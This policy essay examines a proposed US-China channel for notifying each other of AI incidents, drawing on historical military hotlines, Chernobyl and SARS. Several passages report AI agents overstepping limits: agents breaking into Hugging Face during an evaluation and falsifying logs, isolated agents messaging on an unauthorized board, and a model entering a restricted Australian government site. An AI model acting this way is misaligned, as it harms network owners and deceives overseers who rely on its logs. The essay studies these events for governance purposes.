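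In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the US ambassador, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). Green, who then worked on Asia at the White House, recalls that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin and failed. An official quoted in *Geographical* eventually found his Chinese counterpart at a barbecue in Argentina and begged him to get Beijing to take the call. These accounts support the claim that Chinese leaders were out of reach, but they do not establish that anyone tried the presidential hotline.

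**2022.** Freeman and McFarland write that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, could not reach their counterparts during Pelosi's visit. Elmgren and Koh add that China never formally suspended the defense link. This is the weakest of the four cases because neither account includes when the Americans called, which line they used or what answer they received.

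The refused call of February 2023 is the best documented case, because both governments confirm it. U.S. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February, and the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, declined. China's Defense Ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. The two ministers had not spoken since the previous November, though the Pentagon described regular contact at other levels (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

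When Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance vessel in March 2009, a hotline call between the two militaries went unanswered. "It just rang", Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the US Navy, told the Associated Press. The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later.

One well-known success came in the fall of 2020, when Chinese commanders feared that President Trump might start a conflict before the American election. Milley used the defense link to reassure his counterpart that no attack was coming. According to Freeman and McFarland, he knew what to say because the Pentagon had already learned of the Chinese fears through unofficial contacts between the two countries.

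### Why Moscow answered more often

The successes and failures of hotlines are hard to compare because governments keep most crisis messages secret and tend to publicize the ones that reflect well on them. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary, called the Moscow link "invaluable in major crises", but avoiding a war can have many causes, and nobody can know how June 1967 would have gone without the link. The failures are just as hard to weigh, since none of China's refusals led to a war either.

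One explanation is fear. Moscow and Washington built their link after a crisis that had nearly ended in nuclear war, and each believed that the other could destroy it. Freeman and McFarland cite two Chinese scholars who think China's relationship with the United States is different. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts secrecy and the ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, unlike the Soviet Union, is not a military match for the United States, so it cannot be as open as the Americans when the two sides negotiate and build such channels. The success of 2020 fits the fear explanation well, because it is the only time Beijing is known to have feared an imminent American attack. Rinaldi concludes that when China does not respond, its leaders see no immediate threat of escalation. That is plausible, but relying on it would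 be dangerous for an American commander, because silence could also mean that Chinese leaders had not yet agreed on an answer. Fear also does not guarantee that rivals will use a hotline, since the Moscow link was not used in the weeks before the 1967 war.

Routine use does not guarantee that a hotline will work in a crisis. The Soviet link was tested daily, but the Chinese staff on the defense link also answered test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that on anything sensitive the staff promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. Practice kept the equipment and operators ready, but it did not make anyone in authority willing to talk. The yearly naval reviews and the risk reduction centers may have lasted because their routine traffic was useful in itself. In *A Crisis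 in Communication*, Chen (2023) argues against frequent calls and proposes building trust by other means and keeping the hotline for true emergencies.

Elmgren and Koh recommend civilian hosts for an AI channel because, they argue, political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. China's cancellations in 2022 support this argument. But leaders did not use the presidential line in 1999, even though it is civilian. Chinese and Indian officers talk directly over at least six hotlines along their disputed border, and Rinaldi considers these the only Chinese hotlines that work without the 48-hour procedure. On these lines, unlike the others, the commanders at each end can discuss a local clash without first asking their capitals.

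China objects that crisis channels reward the side that causes the crisis. Chinese officials have compared them to seatbelts for speeders, because an American pilot who knows that a telephone call will smooth over a collision can fly closer to the Chinese coast. Green thinks the Chinese military wants American forces to remain "anxious and nervous" about such patrols. The argument has some logic, and it fits the 2001 and 2009 disputes over American surveillance near China. It does not fit the 1999 bombing in Belgrade or the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace.

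In those two cases, refusing the call was a way of showing anger. China also showed anger this way toward Taiwan. It opened a hotline with Taiwan in 2015 and suspended it the next year, after Taiwanese voters elected a president less friendly to unification, as Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment recounts in Mishra's interview *China* (2024). Moscow has generally kept crisis contacts open during disputes. In February 2023, the same month that Wei refused Austin's call, the White House gave the Kremlin a few hours' warning of President Biden's secret trip to Kyiv, even though it was arming Ukraine against Russia.

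The Chinese system is also slow. According to Zhao, a communications office in the leadership compound in Beijing receives a foreign military message and decides which organization should get it. Officials who talk to foreigners without instructions risk accusations of foreign influence, so they wait for the top leaders to settle on a position. This would explain the delays of 12 and 24 hours better than the theory about speeding drivers does. But slow decision-making can't be the whole explanation, because the Soviet leadership was slow and collective too. The Politburo, its top decision-making body, met throughout the Six-Day War and probably approved most of Kosygin's messages, one of which left Moscow ten hours after the decision to send it. Because the link carried text, Soviet leaders could agree on the wording before they replied, whereas a defense minister on a live call has to answer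 immediately.

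## How would an AI incident channel work?

An AI incident channel links two governments, but most of the work of an alert happens before anyone uses it. A company has to notice that something has gone wrong and tell its own government, and officials there have to decide that a rival should know. After the message arrives, the other government has to check it and answer. Suppose an American company is testing autonomous agents, and one gets out of the test and into a hospital's network in southern China.

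### From the developer to the other capital

The company's engineers are likely to know first, because they hold the agent's logs. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, so the logs may mislead the engineers. Even engineers who spot the intrusion may not understand it. AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, according to the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel wants every system to have a containment plan before deployment, so that operators know what to do during those weeks. Companies that rent out computing power could also raise the alarm. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes that they continuously monitor their machines for models that copy themselves without permission.

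The next step is for the company to tell its government. No US federal law specifically requires this, as Lee and Hedlin point out, so the delay has no upper limit. The company may also not know whom to call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine US bodies that help govern frontier AI, including the National Security Agency, the Treasury and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests new models. None is clearly in charge of evaluating models or of talks with China on reducing risk.

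Officials then judge the event against a threshold. Neither government has published one, so American officials would have to argue each case from scratch. Intelligence agencies might object that an alert reveals too much, and trade negotiators might worry about the timing. An agreed threshold would settle much of that argument in advance and could cut the delay from days to hours. It could also determine how senior the officials who receive a message should be. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that the two leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff could handle the hospital case unless patients were in danger.

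The alert also needs a recipient. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, thinks the channel's value depends partly on "who sits at each end". In late September China had not said which agency would handle the channel, according to Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Until both sides name an office to receive alerts, an American official would have to use an embassy or an existing hotline, and the usual procedure for the defense link can take two days. A text link between two permanently staffed offices would take minutes, plus translation time. Paul Triolo expects the work to require dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies.

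The Chinese desk would pass the details to the hospital, whose technicians might need hours or days to search their servers for traces of the agent. The American side would need to know much sooner that someone had read the message. A rule could let a duty officer confirm receipt, and only receipt, without waiting for instructions, because doing so would not commit Beijing to a position. Waiting for instructions has slowed Chinese replies on older hotlines. The full reply could follow once the hospital had checked. If the message says that the company shut the agent down at 11:15, the technicians could also check whether the hostile traffic stopped then.

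Weeks later, specialists from both countries would review the case, ask why the alert took as long as it did and adjust the threshold if necessary. The AI channel has no schedule for such reviews. American and Chinese naval officers already hold similar reviews of encounters at sea and in the air. In Shanghai in November 2026, they reviewed how the rules for such encounters had been applied that year and chose topics for a 2027 working group, Global Times reported.

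### What should trigger an alert?

Three specialists interviewed by VOA gave different accounts of which incidents the channel would cover. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's network and forcing the hospital to close. Sisson divided incidents by cause, separating accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

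An engineer can apply Triolo's trigger on the first day, before anyone knows how much damage the agent has done, but it could produce too many alerts. According to Wang, the British research group CLTR had counted 1,664 cases of AI systems acting out of control by August 2026, including 306 in July alone. Only some of those would involve a break-in in China or the United States, but staff who receive several alerts a day may stop treating them as urgent. Chan's trigger would produce few alerts, all of them important, but they could come too late. By the time Washington sent a warning, for example, a hospital might already have shut down. Sisson's categories would need a level of severity before a duty officer could use them.

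A case that CNN reported in September 2026 fits none of the three well. As Wang retells it, an American military analyst used an AI chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst found the report was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not aware of the matter, so the story depends on CNN's four sources. If it is accurate, an AI error nearly caused an armed boarding of a Chinese ship, though the case involved no break-in, lasting harm or research accident.

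A list of harms will always leave out near misses of this kind. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* handles them with a series of checks. Officials consider whether the event is isolated or part of a pattern, and later rate the harm on a five-level scale. If the harm falls below the threshold, they still ask whether containing the incident requires help from other countries and whether any irreversible damage reaches beyond the place where it happened. A near miss can justify an alert if it reveals a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share. The cargo ship case would probably qualify, because China's armed forces may use similar tools. These checks require more judgment than Triolo's test, and officials who prefer to stay silent can use that judgment to do so.

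The two governments would also have to agree on who decides that an event is a serious threat to national security, and whether each may set its own threshold for reporting. According to Wang, they had not settled either question. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai, quoted in *China US Launch AI Dialogue*, supports reciprocal incident reporting but says China would not accept frameworks that the United States defines alone. A short list of events that both sides must report, with each free to report more, might satisfy her condition.

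### The two IAPS proposals

The most developed public designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American research organization. Elmgren and Koh published a preview after the Beijing summit of May 2026. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually declines.

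Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be bilateral, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and two parties are easier to coordinate than a larger group. It would carry only technical facts about incidents, plus routine messages to keep staff on both sides in practice. Participation would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, but the governments would formally recognize the channel and provide for its renewal to protect it from neglect. Civilian agencies would run it, and the two sides could later widen its scope or admit other countries.

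The channel would cover risks that both countries share, including misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state would go elsewhere, and governments would not use the channel to argue about who was responsible. This sensibly keeps accusations out, but it is hard to apply at the start of an incident. The Chinese hospital in the example would see only an intruder. Its government would most want to ask whether the intruder was an American company's runaway agent or an American intelligence operation, which is a question about attribution. The channel would be more useful if the rules allowed a government to ask "Is this yours?" without making an accusation.

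Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American desk with support from CAISI. State already runs the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI has agreements to test major American laboratories' models before release. An "AI Risk Reduction Center" could have a director from State and a deputy from CAISI. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models. The Cyberspace Administration could instead take the lead, which would put technical staff closer to the channel. It is both a Communist Party organ and a state body, and Elmgren and Koh would have it take part only as a state body.

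These pairings predate September, when trade officials took charge of the dialogue. If the channel stays with those officials, the two governments will have to either build technical desks under them or hand the operation to agencies like those IAPS suggests.

The preview also mentions three tiers that would determine when to use the channel and how it operates in each case, but does not define them. It says the framework draws on the *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum treats information sharing as a continuing, often informal exchange, and incident reporting as a formal notice to an authority after a specific event meets set criteria. Incident response is the work of dealing with the event. A government channel could plausibly be used for all three, with routine exchanges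 in quiet periods, a notification when something happens and closer contact while both sides contain it. Elmgren and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" suggests a legal duty.

Godek and Elmgren's later IAPS proposal is for a standing body, the U.S.–China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue (AIRID). It would have four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
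- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

Godek and Elmgren propose a coordinating group led by appointed representatives, with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists. The group would cover both military and civilian subjects, while existing military channels would adapt to deal with military AI in the physical world. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want senior officials and technical experts in the same delegation, but they favor a modest exchange of technical practices over negotiation. AIRID would need some negotiation, because the two governments would have to agree on the wording of a shared definition.

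AIRID is modeled on the 1998 military maritime agreement, whose meetings stopped in August 2022 and resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. A twenty-month break would do limited harm to a forum that compares definitions, but far more to an alert desk. If the two governments adopt both designs, the desk should be able to keep running while the dialogue is suspended.

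### A specimen notification

IAPS recommends a standard template and says it could be based on existing work, such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. No official template exists for the US–China channel. The sample below is hypothetical and continues the hospital example.

| Field | Specimen entry | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Agent active from 02:10 UTC on 4 March; company noticed at 09:40 UTC on 6 March | How long the company's monitoring missed it |
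| System type | Autonomous agent using an unreleased language model, in an internal test | That a new model exists, and roughly what it can do |
| Affected networks | Appointment servers at one hospital in Guangdong; others possible | What the sender can see inside Chinese networks |
| Containment | Company stopped the agent at 11:15 UTC and canceled its passwords; no known copies | How well the company controls its models |
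| Technical indicators | Internet addresses, account names and digital fingerprints of files the agent used | The company's test systems, and any unpatched software flaw the agent exploited |
| Confidence | High that the agent belongs to this company; low on why it left the test | How good the company's investigators are |
| Contact | Duty officer, secure number, languages spoken | Very little |

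The technical indicators are the most useful field for the hospital, but sending them also carries the most risk. An internet address lets technicians block the intruder and confirm that the warning is real. A description of an unpatched flaw lets them close it, but also gives Chinese intelligence a way into every other network with the same software. The sender could send the addresses immediately and briefly withhold the flaw while the software's maker prepares a repair. The system type needs less detail than engineers might want to give. The hospital has to know that the intruder is an autonomous program that may try several routes, but not which model runs it or how the company trained it.

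The confidence field matters because the first message will often be partly wrong. If investigators need weeks to find a cause, an alert sent on the first day can report what the agent did but not why. The warning would lose most of its value if the sender waited for certainty, but a sender who guesses and later corrects the guess may look dishonest unless the form labeled it as a guess from the start. Numbered updates to the same alert would also help. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. For this form, that means agreeing on who may read it after it arrives.

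### Two incidents from 2026

The two best-known cases show how long it might take before a government could send an alert, though neither involved a Chinese network. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and from press coverage of the break-in.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Days since entry | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 0 | OpenAI agents attack the platform during a cyber evaluation |
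| | 16 July | 5 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| | 20 July | 9 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| | 26 August | 46 | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their findings |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 0 | An OpenAI model enters non-public parts of an Australian government site |
| | 10 September | 84 | The Australian government learns of the entry |

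Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, knew about it before the developer knew that its own agents had caused it. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese platform, Beijing would have had several days to look for a culprit while Washington had nothing to tell it. An American official asked by China on 17 July could truthfully have said that the government knew of no American involvement, but three days later that answer would have been wrong. The attack also weakens the assumption that one office can give an account of the AI system involved. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board.

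The Australian case took much longer. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that the model had entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during internal training and evaluation, and that the company had found no evidence of access to records tied to individual patients. The 84 days include the time OpenAI took to notice and the time it then took to tell Australia. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, and a legal deadline would shorten the second. A faster line between the capitals would have shortened neither, because it only speeds up a warning once someone sends it.

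The triggers described above also give different results for the two cases. An agent's unauthorized access to Hugging Face meets Triolo's test, though Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing about a break-in at an American company. The Medicare entry fails it because Australia is not one of the two countries. On the public evidence, neither case reaches the level of harm Chan describes. Both fit Sisson's category of accidents during AI research. Both could also count as near misses, because they exposed a weakness in how a developer contains its agents, and other developers may have the same weakness.

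Australia could not have relied on its own AI rules to learn of the entry sooner. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 45 Australian provisions on general-purpose AI, only two of which deal with reporting serious incidents. The study uses the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which requires serious harm to have occurred, so an intrusion that reached no patient records would probably not qualify.

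### Who has to report today

| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No specific duty on AI developers | None |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent danger to life |
| White House Accord | Company control teams and auditors to a committee of the company's board | None for individual incidents |
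| Chinese cybersecurity rules | Network operators to the authorities | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others |

Federal work on the subject is at an early stage. The administration's AI Action Plan tasks the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, with adding AI to incident response standards. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented that work in May in *AI Incident Management* and described it as sketching the problem. An executive order in June began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but Asia Society notes that it is voluntary and incomplete.

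California's law, passed in 2025, requires companies to report only a narrow set of events. It applies to a "critical safety incident", which mostly means that someone has died or been injured, or that a catastrophic risk has materialized. The Hugging Face attack is not known to have hurt anyone. It might still count under a clause on models that deceive their developer to evade the developer's controls, since the agents falsified logs. But that clause excludes tests designed to provoke such deception and requires the behavior to show a materially greater catastrophic risk, so lawyers could argue either side. The state may forward a report to the federal government but does not have to, so a company could meet its duty without the report reaching the desk in Washington. European law requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI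 Office "without undue delay", but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* notes that it sets no fixed period.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is newer than these rules and deals more directly with agents that break into other people's systems. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but its steps are voluntary, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for unintended access to technical systems. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an internal team and an outside auditor would check that the controls work and report to an independent committee of the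 board.

The White House task force that oversees AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December its members met the companies and set dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The monitoring is to cover "critical areas", which the signatories had not yet fully defined, according to 凤凰网.

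The Accord helps an incident channel most with detection. A company that watches its agents for unexpected access might have caught the Medicare entry in June. But under the published steps, the company reports bad news to its own directors, and no step requires it to tell the government. Critics object to the voluntary approach as a whole. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology, told AP that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Accord says its steps might later become law, and a reporting deadline would be a small addition to them.

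China has stricter deadlines, but its rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, mainly concern harm to an operator's own network. The hospital in the example would have to report a sufficiently serious intrusion within hours. It is much less clear that a Chinese AI company whose agent had broken into an American hospital would have to report it, because the company's own network would be working normally. In 2025 China also added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and epidemics. China's emergency system has four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* suggests how to apply them to AI, for instance by having developers suspend access to a dangerous model and report to regulators during the response phase. Developers have no existing duty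 to follow these proposals.

A foreign government cannot easily tell from the rules whether such a system works. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on whether an official channel and a legal duty exist, and whether officials have published records of handling specific AI incidents since 2024. Such records would give Washington and Beijing some evidence that the other side's officials hear about incidents in time to pass them on.

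Triolo would develop domestic reporting systems first. Elmgren and Koh accept that these systems are underdeveloped but argue against waiting, because a channel takes time to negotiate and AI risks are growing quickly. Governments can do both at once, since officials can agree on a form, a contact desk in each country and a test message without any new law. But until Congress or the companies change the rules, an American duty officer would depend on developers to report incidents voluntarily.

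## Would a rival report its own AI incidents truthfully?

Even a strict reporting law would only require developers to report incidents to their own government. That government would still have to decide whether to tell its rival, and the rival would have to decide whether to believe it. Governments have reasons to stay silent and reasons to speak, and which are stronger depends largely on who else can see the incident.

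### Reasons to stay silent

An honest report exposes a weakness, such as a software flaw that other laboratories in the same country may share. Admitting a military incident could do more harm. For example, a government that admits its air defense AI mistook an airliner for a missile gives its rival a hint about how to confuse the system.

An incident can also give outsiders their first evidence of a secret capability. If an agent gets into a well-defended network, its developer must have a model able to do so. China may be especially reluctant to reveal such capabilities. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, China's defense posture relies largely on ambiguity about its capabilities and likely responses, above all over Taiwan. That assessment concerns the armed forces in general, but China would probably guard military AI at least as closely.

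Fear of blame can also discourage truthful reporting. After the Hugging Face attack, American state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and some members of Congress demanded hearings, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A company that saw this has a reason to describe its next incident as narrowly as the law allows. In China the risk is more personal. Victor Cha, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor that the impulse in the Chinese military system is "to not be blamed for a mistake" and to avoid giving superiors bad news.

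A government may send a false report in good faith because someone lower down has already softened it. The US government is poorly equipped to catch this. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

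The rival may also use an admission as a pretext for demands or restrictions. Before the September talks, Chinese state television argued that the United States should investigate its own AI companies and submit them to outside audits before asking China to disclose risks. An American alert about a runaway agent would support that argument. Beijing similarly worries that a Chinese incident report could become a reason for tighter American chip controls.

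### Reasons to speak

If a state doesn't report its own AI incident, the state affected has to guess whether it was deliberate. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites specialists who say that AI interference with a nuclear command network could leave the US or China with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Ruhl gives a less extreme example, in which an American autonomous system loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea and behaves strangely. American commanders would want their Chinese counterparts to know that the behavior was unintended.

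This motive is strongest when an incident has already affected the other country. It is much weaker when a model escapes control but nothing leaves the laboratory, even though the other country might learn more from that case. States would therefore probably use a voluntary channel to report accidents that cross borders, but leave out many near misses that do not.

The other side may also find out anyway. The public learned only months later, from CNN, that American forces had nearly boarded the Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's error. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) retold the story two days after CNN's report in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, and included a source's remark that the false report "almost started a war". By then Washington had lost the chance to give its own account first. This case cannot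 show how often secrets come out, because outsiders cannot count the incidents that stayed hidden. But an intrusion always has at least one witness the sender does not control, the owner of the network.

Neither motive requires goodwill. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the survival of its unofficial AI dialogue with Tsinghua University to mutual interest, "not mutual trust". The Center for American Progress suggests that China's leaders probably fear an uncontrollable model from an American lab more than one from their own companies. If so, Beijing has a strong interest in receiving American alerts, and it could hardly expect to keep getting them if it sent none.

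### What happened after Chernobyl and SARS

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometers away, detected radioactivity on a worker's shoes. The staff first suspected their own plant, but similar readings elsewhere and the direction of the wind pointed to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences acknowledging it. The secrecy had delayed disclosure by less than three days and made later Soviet statements harder to believe.

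Soviet scientists were far more open that August, when they presented a detailed account of the explosion to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. It impressed Western experts, but it put most of the blame on the operators and played down faults in the reactor's design. The Soviet Union was still running other reactors of the same type. In 1992 the agency's safety advisers revised their earlier report to give much more weight to the design as a cause. A government that reports an AI incident may likewise describe the events accurately but mislead others about the cause, especially if that cause affects systems it still uses.

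Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to give notice when a release of radioactive material could cross a border and affect another country's safety, but lets each state decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments thus accepted the duty mainly for accidents that foreign instruments would probably detect. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system leaves traces in the victim's logs, but neutral countries can't detect those from a distance as they can fallout.

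China reported SARS late. The first cases appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, but the government did not inform the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003, after the WHO had heard rumors from other sources. In April, a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that hospitals in Beijing were treating far more SARS patients than officials admitted. The government then removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing.

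Partly in response, governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask the state to verify them. The state then has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. States therefore gain less by staying silent, though they may still not answer fully. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on a Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked for details the next day and received them on 3 January. Chinese authorities did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

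A state that reports promptly can suffer for it. In November 2021, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus and their government told the WHO at once. Within days the United States, Britain and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that the bans punished it for its skill at detecting variants. The International Health Regulations discourage unnecessary restrictions but set no penalty for imposing them.

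Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, lists anonymity, enforcement and the action taken after a report among seven choices that shape such a system. Washington could offer AI companies similar terms, but two governments cannot report to each other anonymously, and no regulator above them can promise leniency. The nearest equivalent would be a mutual promise not to publish alerts or use them to justify sanctions. That promise would be hardest to keep after a serious incident, when it would matter most.

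### How much should the recipient believe?

Research on crisis bargaining explains why a sincere message may fail to reassure. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon argued that states hold private information and have incentives to misrepresent it. A government that attacked on purpose wants its victim to believe the attack was an accident, and so does a government that had a real accident. If both would send the same message and could do so without penalty, the message carries no information.

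**Illustration, with hypothetical numbers.** A hospital network in China has suffered an intrusion by an American agent. Before hearing from Washington, Beijing thinks the intrusion was accidental with probability 0.6 and deliberate with probability 0.4. If it was an accident, Washington will say so 90% of the time and otherwise stay silent. Let *L* be the chance that Washington would also say "accident" after a deliberate attack. By Bayes' rule, Beijing's belief after hearing "accident" should be:

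(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × *L*)

The same method gives its belief if no message comes.

| What Beijing receives | *L* = 0.9 (Washington lies freely) | *L* = 0.2 (Washington seldom lies) |
|---|---|---|
| "It was an accident" | 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60 | 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.08) ≈ 0.87 |
| Silence | 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60 | 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.32) ≈ 0.16 |

A message from Washington doesn't change Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident if Washington lies freely. If Washington seldom lies, a message raises that estimate to about 0.87, while silence lowers it to about 0.16. Honest use of a channel therefore makes silence more suspicious, which gives an innocent government another reason to speak.

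Beijing's starting belief matters just as much. Suppose the intrusion came during a confrontation over Taiwan, and Beijing thought an accident only 20% likely. The same message from the same fairly honest sender would raise that to about 53%, which few leaders would find reassuring. A channel may therefore persuade much less in a crisis than in quiet times.

Anything that makes a false claim of accident damaging to the sender or easy to expose lowers *L*. Evidence that the recipient can check for itself could do this. Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes signals, which honest and dishonest governments can send equally easily, from indices, which observers trust because they are hard to fake. Internet addresses and file fingerprints that match the hospital's own logs are close to indices. The sender's logs are weaker evidence because the sender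 could edit them, and so could the agents, as at Hugging Face.

Matching addresses prove whose agent it was, but not whether anyone ordered the attack. The two countries have argued over intent before. In 2015 they agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in ChinaTalk that the agreement was short-lived and that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". The pattern of damage might help establish it. An agent that broke into American and Brazilian sites on the same night and ignored valuable files in all of them looks less like a targeted Chinese operation than one that went straight for a defense contractor.

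The recipient can also consider whether the agent has visibly been contained. Suppose Washington says the company has stopped the agent, and the hostile traffic ends at that moment. Had the attack been deliberate, Washington would have had to give up its access to make the lie convincing. Fearon later called this kind of signal a sunk cost, because the sender bears the loss whether or not anyone believes the message. The signal is less persuasive if the agent had time to copy everything of value before it stopped.

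Repeated use would also give states more reason to report truthfully. Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states often tell the truth because a government caught bluffing will struggle to make others believe it later. A dozen accurate alerts about minor incidents would give each side a reputation for honesty that it would want to protect. Washington could begin with the Hugging Face attack, which Beijing can already partly check. The Center for American Progress proposes a technical briefing on it at which Chinese officials could ask questions. American analysts would have less public material for checking Chinese alerts. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on novel risks. That gap is wide, although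 the organization campaigns for American technological advantage and public reports are not the same as confidential alerts.

A reputation for honesty is a limited safeguard. A government could tell the truth for years and then use its credibility to get a single lie believed before a war, when it no longer expected to need the channel.

### Objections to relying on a channel

Critics worry that a rival could use the channel to deceive. It might report a false emergency to see how the other side reacts, or call an attack an accident while the attack continues. It could tell the same lies through an embassy, but a trusted channel might make them more effective. The recipient can limit the danger by choosing responses that don't depend on believing the rival's account. A hospital should block a reported address whether the intrusion was accidental or deliberate, and blocking it does little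 harm if the alert is false. But no government should agree to install a file, switch off a defense or stand down forces on the basis of a message alone.

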